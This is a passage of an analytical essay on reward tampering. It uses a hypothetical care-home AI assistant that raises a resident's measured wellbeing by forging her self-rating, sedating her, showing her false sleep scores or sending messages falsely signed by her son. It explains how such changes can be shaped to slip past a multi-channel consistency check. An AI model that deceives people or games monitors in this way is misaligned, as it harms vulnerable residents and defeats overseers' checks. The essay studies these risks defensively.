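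Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. They take it as a reason to state assumptions about that connection precisely. Limiting the number of corrupt situations isn't enough for an agent that learns about each situation only by being in it. Their Theorem 16 describes cases with *n* risky situations in which the average regret approaches 1 − 1/*n* per step, or 0.9 when there are ten. This holds even if at most two situations can be corrupt and the agent treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. The majority vote in their later theorem avoids the problem by using observations from other situations. In the care home, though, the observations from the nurse, the wristband and the resident are all of the same sedated woman.

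A natural objection is that we should choose the simpler explanation, because a world in which every contented evening was really miserable and the readings happened to hide it would be absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied a parallel problem, in which an observer tries to infer what people want from what they do. Someone who walks to the dining room at noon may want lunch and be good at getting what they want, or may want to avoid lunch and be consistently terrible at avoiding it, and both explanations predict the same walk.

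Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the person's goals and their way of pursuing them makes the program only slightly longer, so a preference for short programs doesn't rule out the reversed explanation. Part of the argument is informal, because program length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about people that can't come from observation alone.

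Everyone already makes such assumptions, for example that people who say they feel content usually do. That assumption is sensible on evenings when nobody has interfered with the resident, but much weaker when an agent has chosen what to do to her based on what it would lead her to say.

### When the change is uneven

A change to the person goes completely undetected by the cross-check only if it moves the channels in the same proportions as a real improvement would. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) derived this condition for questionnaires in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*. If a treatment affects the answers only through one underlying state, then dividing each answer's average change by its loading (how strongly the answer responds to that state) must give the same number for every answer. For a resident whose heart medicine halves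 the wristband's response, a shift of (1, 2, 2, 2), with the wristband listed first, would match a real improvement, while a sedative that produced (2, 2, 2, 2) would leave a residual.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt turned the condition into a test and applied it to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a set of five statements that people rate from 1 to 7. Earlier studies had found that one underlying factor explained much of the variation in the answers. In a large health survey, higher scores on four of the statements went with a 15% to 28% lower risk of death over the next four years. The fifth, about whether people would change anything if they could live their lives over, was almost unrelated to survival. With data from 12,135 people, the test statistic was 57.25, far above the 5% threshold of 9.49. So answers can appear to reflect one state even when they relate quite differently to an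 outcome outside the questionnaire.

Drugs also often affect some symptoms more than others. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) analysed 24 trials of a common type of antidepressant, with 5,313 patients. Clinical researchers had scored each patient on 17 symptoms. The average effect on a symptom was −0.20 on the model's scale, where negative means improvement, and the standard deviation across symptoms was 0.18. For a similar symptom not among the 17, plausible effects ranged from −0.58 to +0.17, so the drug could make some symptoms worse. Its known side effects include insomnia and loss of appetite, which are also scored as symptoms of depression.

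Conversation can also improve some aspects of a person's condition and not others. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which an AI that sought a relationship with its users temporarily lifted their mood but didn't improve their psychosocial health.

This gives the evaluator some hope of detecting tampering, because a drug or a persuasive chatbot will rarely change every measurement exactly as a real improvement would. But the antidepressants in those trials also had uneven effects, and they reduced depression on average. An uneven change suggests that something has affected the measurements by an unusual route, but it could just as well be good treatment.

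The residual also has to be large enough to notice. In a longer version of their paper on power grids, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) extended the attack to false readings that don't fit perfectly but stay within the test's error tolerance. The table shows this for the care home, using the same test as before and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Change in the four channels | Rise in the reward | Chance of an alarm if the error is 0.5 | Chance of an alarm if the error is 1 |
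|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 2.0 | 5% | 5% |
| (2.5, 2, 2, 1.5) | 2.0 | 19% | 8% |
| (3, 2, 2, 1) | 2.0 | 65% | 19% |
| (2, 2, 2, 0) | 1.5 | 84% | 27% |

The change in the first row is no more likely to cause an alarm than an evening on which nothing happened. In the second row, the wristband moves by a point more than the log, and the check still usually misses the difference. Real channels may do worse than either column. If they correlate at only 0.28, as different people's reports on a child do, and have equal loadings, the error has about 2.6 times the variance of the state.

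Repeated readings help here, as they do against forgery. If the change in the second row lasts a week and the evaluator averages seven evenings, the chance of an alarm rises from 19% to about 90% with the smaller error, and from 8% to roughly 30% with the larger one. This again assumes errors on different evenings are independent. Averaging doesn't make the change in the first row easier to detect, because its residual stays at 0 over any number of evenings.

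### What happens when consistency earns reward

Developers might respond by building the cross-check into the reward, so that the assistant loses points when the channels conflict. Suppose the assistant's score is the average rise in the four channels minus half the sum of the squared residuals. The figures below are invented and leave out random error.

| What the assistant does | Change in the four channels | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
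|---|---|---|---|
| Forges her self-rating | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Arranges a visit from a friend | (0, 2, 1, 1) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Gets her a sedative | (2, 2, 2, 0) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gets her a sedative and has staff take her on walks | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The wristband comes first in every row except the top one, where the self-rating comes first. As the developers wanted, the penalty makes forgery worse than doing nothing and removes the benefit of giving the sedative alone. But it also removes the benefit of the friend's visit, because excitement kept the resident's pulse up while her mood improved. The sedative with walks keeps its full score and is now the only option that earns anything.

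This is an inference from how optimisation works. When two actions raise the readings equally, the one that leaves a smaller residual scores higher, so training makes it more frequent, even if the assistant doesn't know that a cross-check exists. An agent that understands the check could look for such actions deliberately, and would have a reason to add the walks even though they did nothing for the resident.

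The same pressure can favour good care. A programme that improved her sleep, company and appetite together would also move all four channels and score well. The penalty favours broad changes over narrow ones, so whether the assistant chooses good care or a well-disguised sedative depends on which it can find and carry out more easily. That may be the sedative, because it needs only one signature, while improving her social life may take months.

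Developers can reduce the pressure by keeping the cross-check out of the reward and using it only to decide when a person should investigate. But if they retrain or replace the assistant each time the alarm sounds and keep the versions that never trigger it, they are still selecting for actions with small residuals, only more slowly.

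## Which real interventions move several measurements at once?

The care-home sedative is invented, but doctors and psychologists have shifted several measurements of real people at once. Muscle relaxants act on the body, false sleep scores act on the mind, and antipsychotic drugs for people with dementia can act on both. These cases show which measurements can go wrong together and what it took to find out, but not how often an agent would exploit the weakness, because nobody involved was trying to earn a reward.

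### Awake but paralysed

During many operations, the anaesthetist gives the patient a muscle relaxant as well as an anaesthetic. The relaxant paralyses the muscles, which makes it easier to insert a breathing tube, but it doesn't make the patient unconscious. According to *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* (Halder, Juel and colleagues), anaesthetists use relaxants in 62% of general anaesthetics. If the anaesthetic is too weak or wears off first, the patient can be awake but unable to move or speak. An estimated one patient in 900 remembers being awake.

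A paralysed patient lies still whether asleep or awake, so the anaesthetist may also use a brain monitor. Sensors on the forehead record the EEG, the electrical activity of the brain, and software turns it into an index from 0 to 100. The best-studied index is the bispectral index, or BIS. Fully awake people score in the high 90s, and anaesthetists aim for a score below 60 during surgery.

*Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, an essay on anaesthesia, describes what happens to the bispectral index (BIS) when people take a muscle relaxant without an anaesthetic. In 2003, three researchers tried this on themselves, and their BIS fell from 96 or 97 to lows between 9 and 64. In 2015, Peter Schuller and colleagues repeated the experiment with two relaxants and two newer versions of the monitor on ten volunteers, who all stayed awake throughout. The median BIS fell to 66 with one drug and 73 with the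 other, values that suggest sedation rather than full anaesthesia. But the lowest readings on the two monitors were 44 and 47, and some volunteers stayed below 60 for several minutes.

The volunteers' brain activity hadn't changed, and their raw EEG looked the same as before except for the loss of signals from muscles and eye movements. Muscles in the forehead and scalp produce electrical signals that overlap with fast brain waves, and the sensors pick up both. When the relaxant paralyses the muscles, the index can fall even though the brain is as active as before. Muscle activity is therefore a common cause of two apparently separate signs of wakefulness, movement and a high index, so an anaesthetist who compared them would find that they agreed.

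A second or third monitor wouldn't necessarily have exposed the error. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery replayed the recordings to two other brands of monitor. The GE Entropy monitor's main index fell below 60 in 17 of 19 trials (*Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, 2023), and the Conox monitor's index of consciousness did so in 15 of 19 (*Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block*, 2025). The monitors analyse the EEG differently, but the missing muscle signal caused the same error in all of them.

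A brain monitor that misreads patients who are both awake and paralysed can still reduce unintended awareness on average. *Paralyzed while awake* notes that at least six clinical trials that allowed relaxants found less unintended awareness with BIS monitoring. Two of them compared BIS with alarms on anaesthetic gas concentration, so they lacked a true control group. Researchers who reconstructed the BIS software also found no step that deliberately uses muscle activity, although they accept that a relaxant may lower the index.

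Halder and colleagues show how developers could overlook such a fault. They used EEGs from six volunteers in three conditions: awake, awake and paralysed, and sedated and paralysed. They trained software to tell the first condition from the third, and it did so almost perfectly with several measures. They then tested it on EEGs from the volunteers when they were awake and paralysed. Using a measure of the signal's unpredictability, which had been among the best, the software classified every five-second segment as unaware.

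In the training data, everyone who was awake had working muscles and no one who was sedated did, so the software could score well by detecting muscle activity rather than wakefulness. Only the awake and paralysed condition could show which of the two it was detecting. A care home would have the same problem if it tested its cross-check only on ordinary evenings, when calm and contentment usually go together.

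Alpha waves are a slower brain rhythm that overlaps less with muscle signals. Their strength did much better, classifying 93% of the segments correctly, but with only six volunteers, the confidence interval ran from 44% to 97%. Halder and colleagues also doubt that alpha waves would work with every anaesthetic, because different drugs affect them differently.

### A hand the drug doesn't reach

Schuller's volunteers could still communicate because the researchers had kept the relaxant out of one arm. This is the isolated forearm technique, which Tunstall introduced in the 1970s, according to *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*. In surgery, the anaesthetist puts the patient to sleep, inflates a cuff to stop blood flowing to one forearm, and then injects the relaxant. The drug paralyses the rest of the body but doesn't reach that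 hand. The anaesthetist can let the cuff down once little of the drug is still circulating.

The anaesthetist then tells the patient to squeeze with the free hand. The request is essential because patients in these studies consistently don't move the hand spontaneously to show that they're aware. Without the request, the hand would look as still as the rest of the body.

In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), researchers at six sites tried this with 260 adults after inserting the breathing tube. Twelve patients (4.6%) responded to the command, and five of them reported pain with a second squeeze. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

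The brain monitors gave only weak warning. After the tube went in, the average index was 52 in patients who responded and 43 in those who didn't, with a standard deviation of 16 in both groups. If the readings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen responder would have a higher index than a non-responder chosen the same way only about 65% of the time. Signs of the body's stress response distinguished the groups better, appearing in 50% of responders and 2.4% of non-responders.

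Younger patients may respond more often. In a later international study of 338 people aged 18 to 40, 37 (11%) responded, including 13% of the women and 6% of the men. Patients who received anaesthetic continuously before the tube went in were less likely to respond. The researchers also read out nonsense sentences to see whether any sound would produce a movement. Thirteen patients responded only to the command and four only to the nonsense, so a few of the squeezes may not have been answers to the command.

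Response rates also depend on when anaesthetists ask patients to respond and which drugs they use. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point while going under or during the anaesthetic.

A relaxant thus stops movement and speech, makes the patient look asleep to staff, and can lower the index. The raw EEG and the free hand stay informative. The relaxant bypasses the hand, just as injected insulin bypasses C-peptide in the insulin cases. Asking patients afterwards is a poor substitute because the anaesthetic can prevent them from forming memories. The next day, the five people who signalled pain would honestly have given the same answer as those who had felt nothing.

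### A false score on waking

A false number on a screen can also change what people report. Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia*, gave 22 people with insomnia a wrist movement sensor and a small bedside display. For three mornings the display showed a sleep-quality score of either 1 (poor) or 4 (good). The participants thought the score came from the sensor, but the researchers had fixed it in advance.

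After a poor score, people rated their negative thoughts at about 4.5 out of 10, compared with 3.3 after a good one. They also reported more sleepiness, checked themselves more for signs of tiredness, and took more precautions, such as napping or cancelling plans. The sensor recorded 7.2 hours of sleep before a poor score and 7.3 before a good one. People who had slept for more than 6.5 hours but saw a poor score checked themselves for tiredness more than people who had slept less but saw a good score.

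All the daytime results, including those about behaviour, were self-reports from diaries. *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018) describes a larger experiment that added laboratory tests. The researchers gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that displayed false feedback about their sleep at their usual waking time. 31 of them received positive feedback and 32 received negative feedback.

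By evening, the people given bad feedback rated themselves 0.79 standard deviations less alert and 0.55 standard deviations more sleepy or tired. The groups didn't differ significantly on a test of vigilance (a gap of 0.12) or a test of how strongly sleep-related cues drew their attention (0.20). With 63 people, each gap has a margin of error of about half a standard deviation, so the vigilance test may have missed a moderate effect.

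The change in reported alertness would be hard to detect on one evening. In the earlier two-channel check, with a correlation of 0.28, a shift of 0.79 standard deviations would trigger an alarm about 10% of the time, compared with 5% on evenings without tampering.

### What else a false number can change

Other studies have used different numbers and measured other outcomes. *Placebo sleep affects cognitive functioning* (2014) reports on 164 people, some of whom were told that they had spent an above-average or below-average share of the night in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. In *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* (2020), clocks ran fast or slow so that 16 healthy people would misjudge whether they had had five or eight hours to sleep. For *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (2022), Robson, Ellis and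 Elder emailed each of 54 self-described good sleepers a single score of 92 or 22 out of 100.

In *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023) gave 162 adults an Apple Watch and, for four weeks, showed some of them step counts 40% below or 40% above their actual count.

| Experiment | What changed | What didn't change |
|---|---|---|
| *Placebo sleep affects cognitive functioning* | Scores on mental arithmetic and on listing words | Scores on remembering digits and on matching symbols to digits |
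| *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* | Reaction time and some brain waves | Slow brain waves, when people wrongly believed they had slept less |
| Robson and colleagues | Nothing | Tension before sleep, reported sleep, anxiety |
| Zahrt and colleagues, count too low | Mental health, self-esteem, reported diet, blood pressure, heart rate | Actual steps, weight, aerobic capacity |
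| Zahrt and colleagues, count too high | Little | Beliefs about their own activity, actual steps, most other outcomes |

A performance test therefore doesn't reliably expose a false score. People who had five hours to sleep but thought they'd had eight reacted faster than those who knew the truth. If an evaluator used reaction time to check a resident's rating, the false score might improve both the rating and the reaction time. But this was a small exploratory study, and the vigilance test in the insomnia experiment didn't show the effect.

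Robson and colleagues suggest that healthy sleepers may resist a single bad score, or that a score has to appear repeatedly to do harm. The first explanation is doubtful because their volunteers averaged 9.3 on a standard sleep questionnaire, and Semler and Harvey had treated anything above 5 as a sign of disturbed sleep. The email was also a weaker intervention than a display beside the bed every morning.

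The step-count experiment is the most similar to the care home case, because one false number changed both self-reports and bodily signals. People who saw low counts had a resting heart rate about 3.5 beats a minute higher, and an average blood pressure about 3.6 units higher, than people who saw accurate ones. Zahrt and colleagues call their results preliminary and didn't correct for testing many outcomes, but seven of the 18 outcomes they list differed at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one.

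An agent that wants a higher reward needs good news to work, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that bad news works. The inflated step count did not convince people that they were more active than they had thought. Both insomnia experiments compared good feedback with bad and had no group that received no feedback, so the bad feedback alone could have caused the whole difference.

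People also don't believe everything their devices show them. In the interviews for *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), fourteen people ignored mismatches between their data and how they felt because they trusted their own feelings. Another, a smartwatch wearer, was satisfied with a night's sleep until a poor score appeared, then felt that the sleep hadn't been so good. *AI Solutionism and Digital Self-Tracking with Wearables* (2025) describes people who wore a sleep-tracking ring for a year and reported that it had helped their sleep and habits, although the ring's data showed no improvement. The paper suggests that they may have wanted the device to work.

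### From one number to several channels

Semler and Harvey explain the spread as a chain of reactions. Someone who concludes on waking that they slept badly starts to worry about the day. They then look for heavy eyes, aches and poor concentration, and notice sensations they would otherwise have ignored. They may also nap, skip exercise or cancel a lunch. These sensations and behaviors give them more reasons to believe they slept badly.

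In the care home, this chain could affect three of the four channels. Suppose the assistant shows the resident a false sleep score of 92. She expects a good day, so she rates it a point higher than usual. She also goes to lunch and tells the nurse that she slept well, which raises the log and the nurse's rating by half a point each. The wristband's own score, which the evaluator receives directly, doesn't change.

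With the wristband listed first, the departures from her usual levels are (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5). The reward rises by 0.5, as it did when the assistant forged her self-rating. But with the smaller error, the test statistic is 2, well under the threshold, compared with 12 for the forgery. These shifts are invented, and they assume that good news improves her condition.

The sensor's record stayed accurate in the experiments that measured sleep or steps, and the researchers knew the displayed numbers were false because they had made them up. An evaluator would need to compare what the resident saw with what the sensor recorded. A cross-check of the four channels doesn't include this comparison, because the displayed score isn't one of them.

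### Antipsychotics in dementia

People with dementia may shout, pace, hit out or resist care, which doctors call agitation. *Pharmacotherapy of Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms of Dementia*, a review, recommends trying non-drug approaches first but notes that these often have limited effect. So doctors also prescribe drugs, including antipsychotics, often for uses that regulators haven't approved. According to the review, a patient's circumstances may justify long-term antipsychotic treatment despite its link to a higher risk of death.

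An antipsychotic can calm a resident with dementia by easing a frightening delusion, and it can also make them drowsy. Either effect could lower a nurse's agitation rating and the amount of pacing in the behavioural record. A drowsy resident may also complain less. Many residents with dementia can't rate themselves, so self-report is often unavailable as a check.

A resident who is settled while taking an antipsychotic might also have become settled without it. The DART-AD trial, described in *Antipsychotics in Alzheimer's disease*, tested this in 165 people with Alzheimer's disease who had been taking an antipsychotic for at least three months. Researchers randomly assigned them to continue the drug or switch to a placebo. The outcomes included cognitive tests and the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, in which a carer rates symptoms such as agitation and delusions.

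The inventory scores were similar in the two groups at six and twelve months. If the drugs had still been keeping most of these people calm, the placebo group should have gotten worse. The main cognitive test also showed no reliable difference, although the placebo group scored 8 points higher at twelve months. These results concern continued treatment, so the drugs may have helped when the patients first took them.

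Two weaknesses limit what the trial can show. Only 77 people were still in their assigned groups after six months. The researchers also excluded anyone they thought might suffer more because of the trial, which may have ruled out some of the people who needed the drugs most.

Other evidence on withdrawal is similarly mixed. The pharmacotherapy review cites a meta-analysis by Declercq and colleagues, which found that people with Alzheimer's disease can stop long-term antipsychotics without their behaviour getting worse. According to the review, however, symptoms can return, and the effects of stopping on cognition, quality of life and survival remain uncertain. Guidelines recommend regular attempts to withdraw the drugs, which could help staff find out whether a particular resident still benefits.

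Survival is useful evidence because a drug can't improve it merely by making someone look calm. But the evidence on antipsychotics and survival is mixed. *Carer coping and resident agitation as predictors of quality of life* followed 1,470 people with dementia in English care homes, of whom 508 died during the study. After adjustment for age, sex, severity of dementia and other factors, people taking antipsychotics died at almost exactly the same rate as the rest (a hazard ratio of 0.998, where 1 means equal rates).

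That result doesn't rule out harm. The confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 1.33, which allows for a death rate a quarter lower or a third higher. Doctors also chose who received the drugs, so the two groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

In the same analysis, staff ratings of a resident's quality of life didn't predict survival either (hazard ratio 0.999). Death records can therefore add information that the nurse's rating lacks, but using them requires many residents and a long wait. At the study's death rate, a home with 40 residents would have about 14 deaths over the period, give or take 3 by chance. If every resident took a drug that raised the chance of dying by a fifth, there would be about 17 deaths, which is within the ordinary variation.

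## When is a change in the person help, and when is it tampering?

An evaluator can't call a consistent improvement false without some idea of what counts as a real gain in wellbeing, and philosophers have disagreed about that for more than two thousand years.

Suppose that one of these five things has happened to the resident in the care home:

- She recovers from a long chest infection.
- She has depression, and an antidepressant relieves it.
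- A nurse gives her sugar pills for her aching knees. She takes them for painkillers, and her knees hurt less.
- The assistant sends her a warm message every evening and signs it with her son's name. Her son hasn't been in touch.
- She isn't ill, but a drug makes her content whatever happens. It doesn't make her drowsy or wear off.

In each case she feels better, looks better, and eats and walks more. All four channels rise by 2 points, and every residual is 0.

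### Three accounts of a good life

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three groups, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out with their main difficulties.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. They count a lasting rise in felt happiness as a gain whatever its source, so on their view all five changes help her and the channels were right. A hedonist might still oppose the lie because discovering it could make her miserable, but that objection rests on a prediction about her future happiness. Even on this theory, the sedative from earlier sections could fail to help her if it left her too drowsy to complain but no happier.

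Critics object that simple hedonism implies that an oyster's life of dim pleasure, if long enough, would be better than eighty good years as a human. Some hedonists accept this implication. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures are better in kind than others, so an afternoon with a friend might be worth more than a week of drugged contentment. A rating from 0 to 10 would not show this difference in kind.

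Desire theorists hold that people are well off when they get what they want. The resident wants her son to write, and the forged messages only make her think he has, so her higher rating is mistaken. The contentment drug is harder to judge, because if it removes her wish for a visit and only present desires count, she has lost nothing.

Derek Parfit's imaginary addictive drug shows why we can't judge a change just by adding up the desires it satisfies. The drug is free and gives no pleasure, but users crave it every morning and suffer badly without it. Taking it would satisfy a strong desire every day, which seems a poor reason to start. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about the shape of a whole life, or to the desires people would have if fully informed. If the resident had always wanted her happiness to depend on the people she loves, the contentment drug frustrates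 that desire. Another woman might have wanted peace of mind above all else, and her readings would look the same.

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people for reasons other than the pleasure they give or the desires they satisfy. Many find this elitist, because it implies that something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Hybrid theorists avoid this implication by holding that such goods benefit a person only when she also wants or enjoys them.

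| Change | Pleasure | Satisfied desire | List of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Antidepressant | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Placebo | Gain | Gain, unless she minds being misled | Relief, at a small cost in knowledge |
| Comforting lie | Gain while it lasts | No gain in what she most wants | Loss of knowledge, and no real contact with her son |
| Contentment drug | Gain | Depends on which desires count | Depends on what else is left in her life |

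The theories agree on recovery and the antidepressant, and nearly agree on the placebo. They disagree about the lie and the contentment drug, which might also be the easiest changes for a reward-seeking assistant to produce.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that could make you feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes on your brain. You wouldn't know you were in the tank. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things as well as experience them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in touch with a reality that people haven't made.

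In 1989 Nozick added a case closer to the forged messages. A person's life feels wonderful, but the friends who praise their work laugh at them behind their back, their partner is unfaithful and their children detest them. Few of us would wish that life on our children, even if they never found out.

Most people refuse Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the case to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality. But they may have disliked giving up the life they had, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose to leave when they knew nothing about their real life, 50% when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and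 13% when they were really in a maximum security prison. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain much of the reluctance to plug in.

The reversed story has the opposite bias, since staying in the machine is the status quo. Weijers tried to remove both biases by asking participants what was best for a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had been in the machine. About 55% of participants said he should choose the machine.

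Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replied that people can value reality and still think a much happier life outweighs it. He rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls this study badly flawed because nobody could answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, since Rowland asked people to explain their choices and only one of the 73 thought it made no difference. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have a better objection. They think moral approval distorts such comparisons, because a real life can do some good in the world, and this might make it seem better for the person living it.

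So most people seem to place some value on reality, but many would trade it for enough happiness. The resident's choice between a comforting lie and a lonelier truth is closer to Weijers's story, on which people split almost evenly, than to Rowland's.

People may object less to the contentment drug than to the machine. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that raises happiness without changing what people perceive, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. Part of the increase may be because a pill is more familiar than a tank.

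### Getting used to less

People can also become content by giving up hope. The economist Amartya Sen argued that this makes happiness a poor measure of wellbeing, because someone in dire circumstances may learn to be pleased with little. He wrote that what seems possible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* compares this with a narrower idea from Jon Elster, in which people unconsciously drop a desire because it hurts to want what they can't have. Elster's account describes only the process, while Sen's argument also needs a standard for calling the circumstances dire that doesn't depend on the person's own feelings.

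After a year without a call, the resident might stop expecting one, and her ratings might rise from 4 to 6 without any tampering. An assistant could speed this up by remarking every evening that grown-up children rarely call, and the remarks might be true.

Sen's argument risks letting outsiders overrule people about their own lives. One reply is that deprived people often don't prefer their situation. They make the best of bad options and would take a better one if they had it, so the fault lies in their circumstances, not their desires. Research on disability also gives outsiders reason for caution, because their expectations may be wrong. *The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes* describes the "disability paradox", a term from 1999 for the finding that people with disabilities report a much better quality of life than others expect.

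Based on this reply, staff could see that the resident is offered what she no longer asks for. If her son proposes a visit and she is delighted, she still wanted visits but had given up hope of them. If she declines, staff learn less, since she may have found a life she likes better or may have adapted more deeply.

### When the yardstick moves

A person's ratings can also change because she starts using the scale differently, which researchers call response shift. Her standards may change, so that a day she once would have called a 4 is now a 6. She may give more weight to family and less to mobility, or change what she means by quality of life.

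*Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)* (Ring, Höfer and colleagues, 2005) reports on 117 people in Dublin and Belfast who had lost all their teeth and received new, high-quality dentures. Each person named the five most important areas of their life, rated how each was going and weighted it by importance, for a total score out of 100. The average was 75.0 before treatment and 73.2 three months later, so the dentures seemed to have had no effect.

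The researchers then asked people to rate their earlier situation again, as they now saw it. This is called a then-test, and the average was 69.2. The two ways of calculating the change are:

by the original ratings: 73.2 − 75.0 = −1.8

by the later standard: 73.2 − 69.2 = +4.0

The 5.8-point gap is the measured response shift. Four out of five people had also named at least one different area of life.

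The later standard isn't necessarily better. These people now knew what good dentures were like, but they may also have misremembered their old lives or wanted to believe in the treatment. Jakola, Solheim and colleagues (2016), in *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, list faulty recall among the weaknesses of the then-test. They gave one to 73 people six months after brain tumour surgery and found no shift on average. But in hindsight, people who had got worse rated their earlier state lower and people who had improved rated it higher, so both changes looked smaller.

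Most such shifts are modest. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies. Response shift appeared in 130 of them, but in only 793 of the 4,868 effects tested. When people's standards moved, their ratings typically changed by 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations. In the two-channel check at a correlation of 0.28, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 5.5%.

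Placebos show why the distinction matters. *Using classification and regression tree modelling to investigate response shift patterns* describes 31 people who received a placebo for sensitive teeth. The study found that 48.8% reported better quality of life although their sensitivity had persisted or got worse, and suggests that they may have lowered their standards. A hedonist would say their lives had improved if their teeth bothered them less, but not if they had only lowered their standards. The group is too small to show which of these happened.

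A change in the standard patients use to rate their condition can also be part of recovery. Bulteau, Sauvaget and colleagues (2019), in *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect*, note that people with depression tend to interpret their experiences in ways biased against themselves, so an effective antidepressant might make their ratings more accurate as well as higher. Psychotherapists often try to change how patients judge events. Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*, reanalysed four trials and found signs of response shift in all the treated groups, and weaker or opposite shifts in some of the untreated ones. Correcting for response shift barely changed the results. They add that such a shift can itself be a benefit.

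### Five tests for a legitimate change

If people can't agree on which results are good, they might still agree on which ways of changing someone are acceptable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)* points out that an AI system that serves a person's current preferences may manipulate that person, and that preventing this requires a line between legitimate and illegitimate changes in what people value. Here are five possible ways to draw that line, applied to the five changes.

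| Test | Recovery | Antidepressant | Placebo | Comforting lie | Contentment drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gave informed consent | Not needed if she heals unaided | Yes, if staff explained it | No | No | Yes, if she chose it |
| She approves once the influence has gone | Yes | Usually | Perhaps | Probably not | Unclear |
| It doesn't depend on false beliefs | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| She keeps her abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the drug |
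| It works through her reasons | No | No | Partly | Yes, but the reasons are false | No |

Requiring informed consent rules out the lie and permits the antidepressant, as most people would want. *Constructive Alignment (2026)* describes how bioethicists tie consent to a person's capacity, to separate her own preferences from those that coercion or illness has produced. But antibiotics help a woman who is unconscious with an infection, even though she can't agree to them. Consent can also be too easy to get. A lonely resident might knowingly choose the contentment drug because nobody has offered her company.

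Asking for her approval afterwards works well as a test of the lie. Staff could tell her who wrote the messages, give her time to recover from the news and ask whether she is glad to have had them. The test works badly for depression, because if she stops the antidepressant and relapses, the illness may lead her to call the treatment worthless. It would also wrongly approve Parfit's drug, since anyone deprived of it would beg to have it back.

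A ban on false beliefs rules out the forged messages but allows the contentment drug, because a resident on the drug can know that her son hasn't rung and not mind. It also rules out the placebo, which involves a false belief, even though her knees do hurt less.

A person's abilities to remember, decide, notice that something is wrong and complain about it deserve protection because they allow her to object. Antipsychotics can weaken these abilities, which is a problem for staff who care for people with dementia. But checking whether a change weakens them doesn't reliably separate tampering from help. The forged messages leave them all intact, and strong pain relief may dull them even when it is what a dying woman wants most.

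Under the last test, a change counts as help if it gives her something to think about and respond to, such as a visit, good news or a persuasive argument. This rules out the contentment drug, but it also rules out the antibiotic and allows the lie, since a letter from her son would be an excellent reason to be happy. Requiring the reasons to be true rules out the lie but still allows the nightly remarks about children who seldom ring, which give her true reasons to expect less.

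No single test sorts all five changes correctly, but the lie fails the tests of consent and truth, and probably the test of later approval. These failures are enough to call it an illegitimate influence without settling what wellbeing is. Even a hedonist can agree, because a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone might think that a drug slipped into the resident's tea made her better off and still insist that nobody had the right to put it there.

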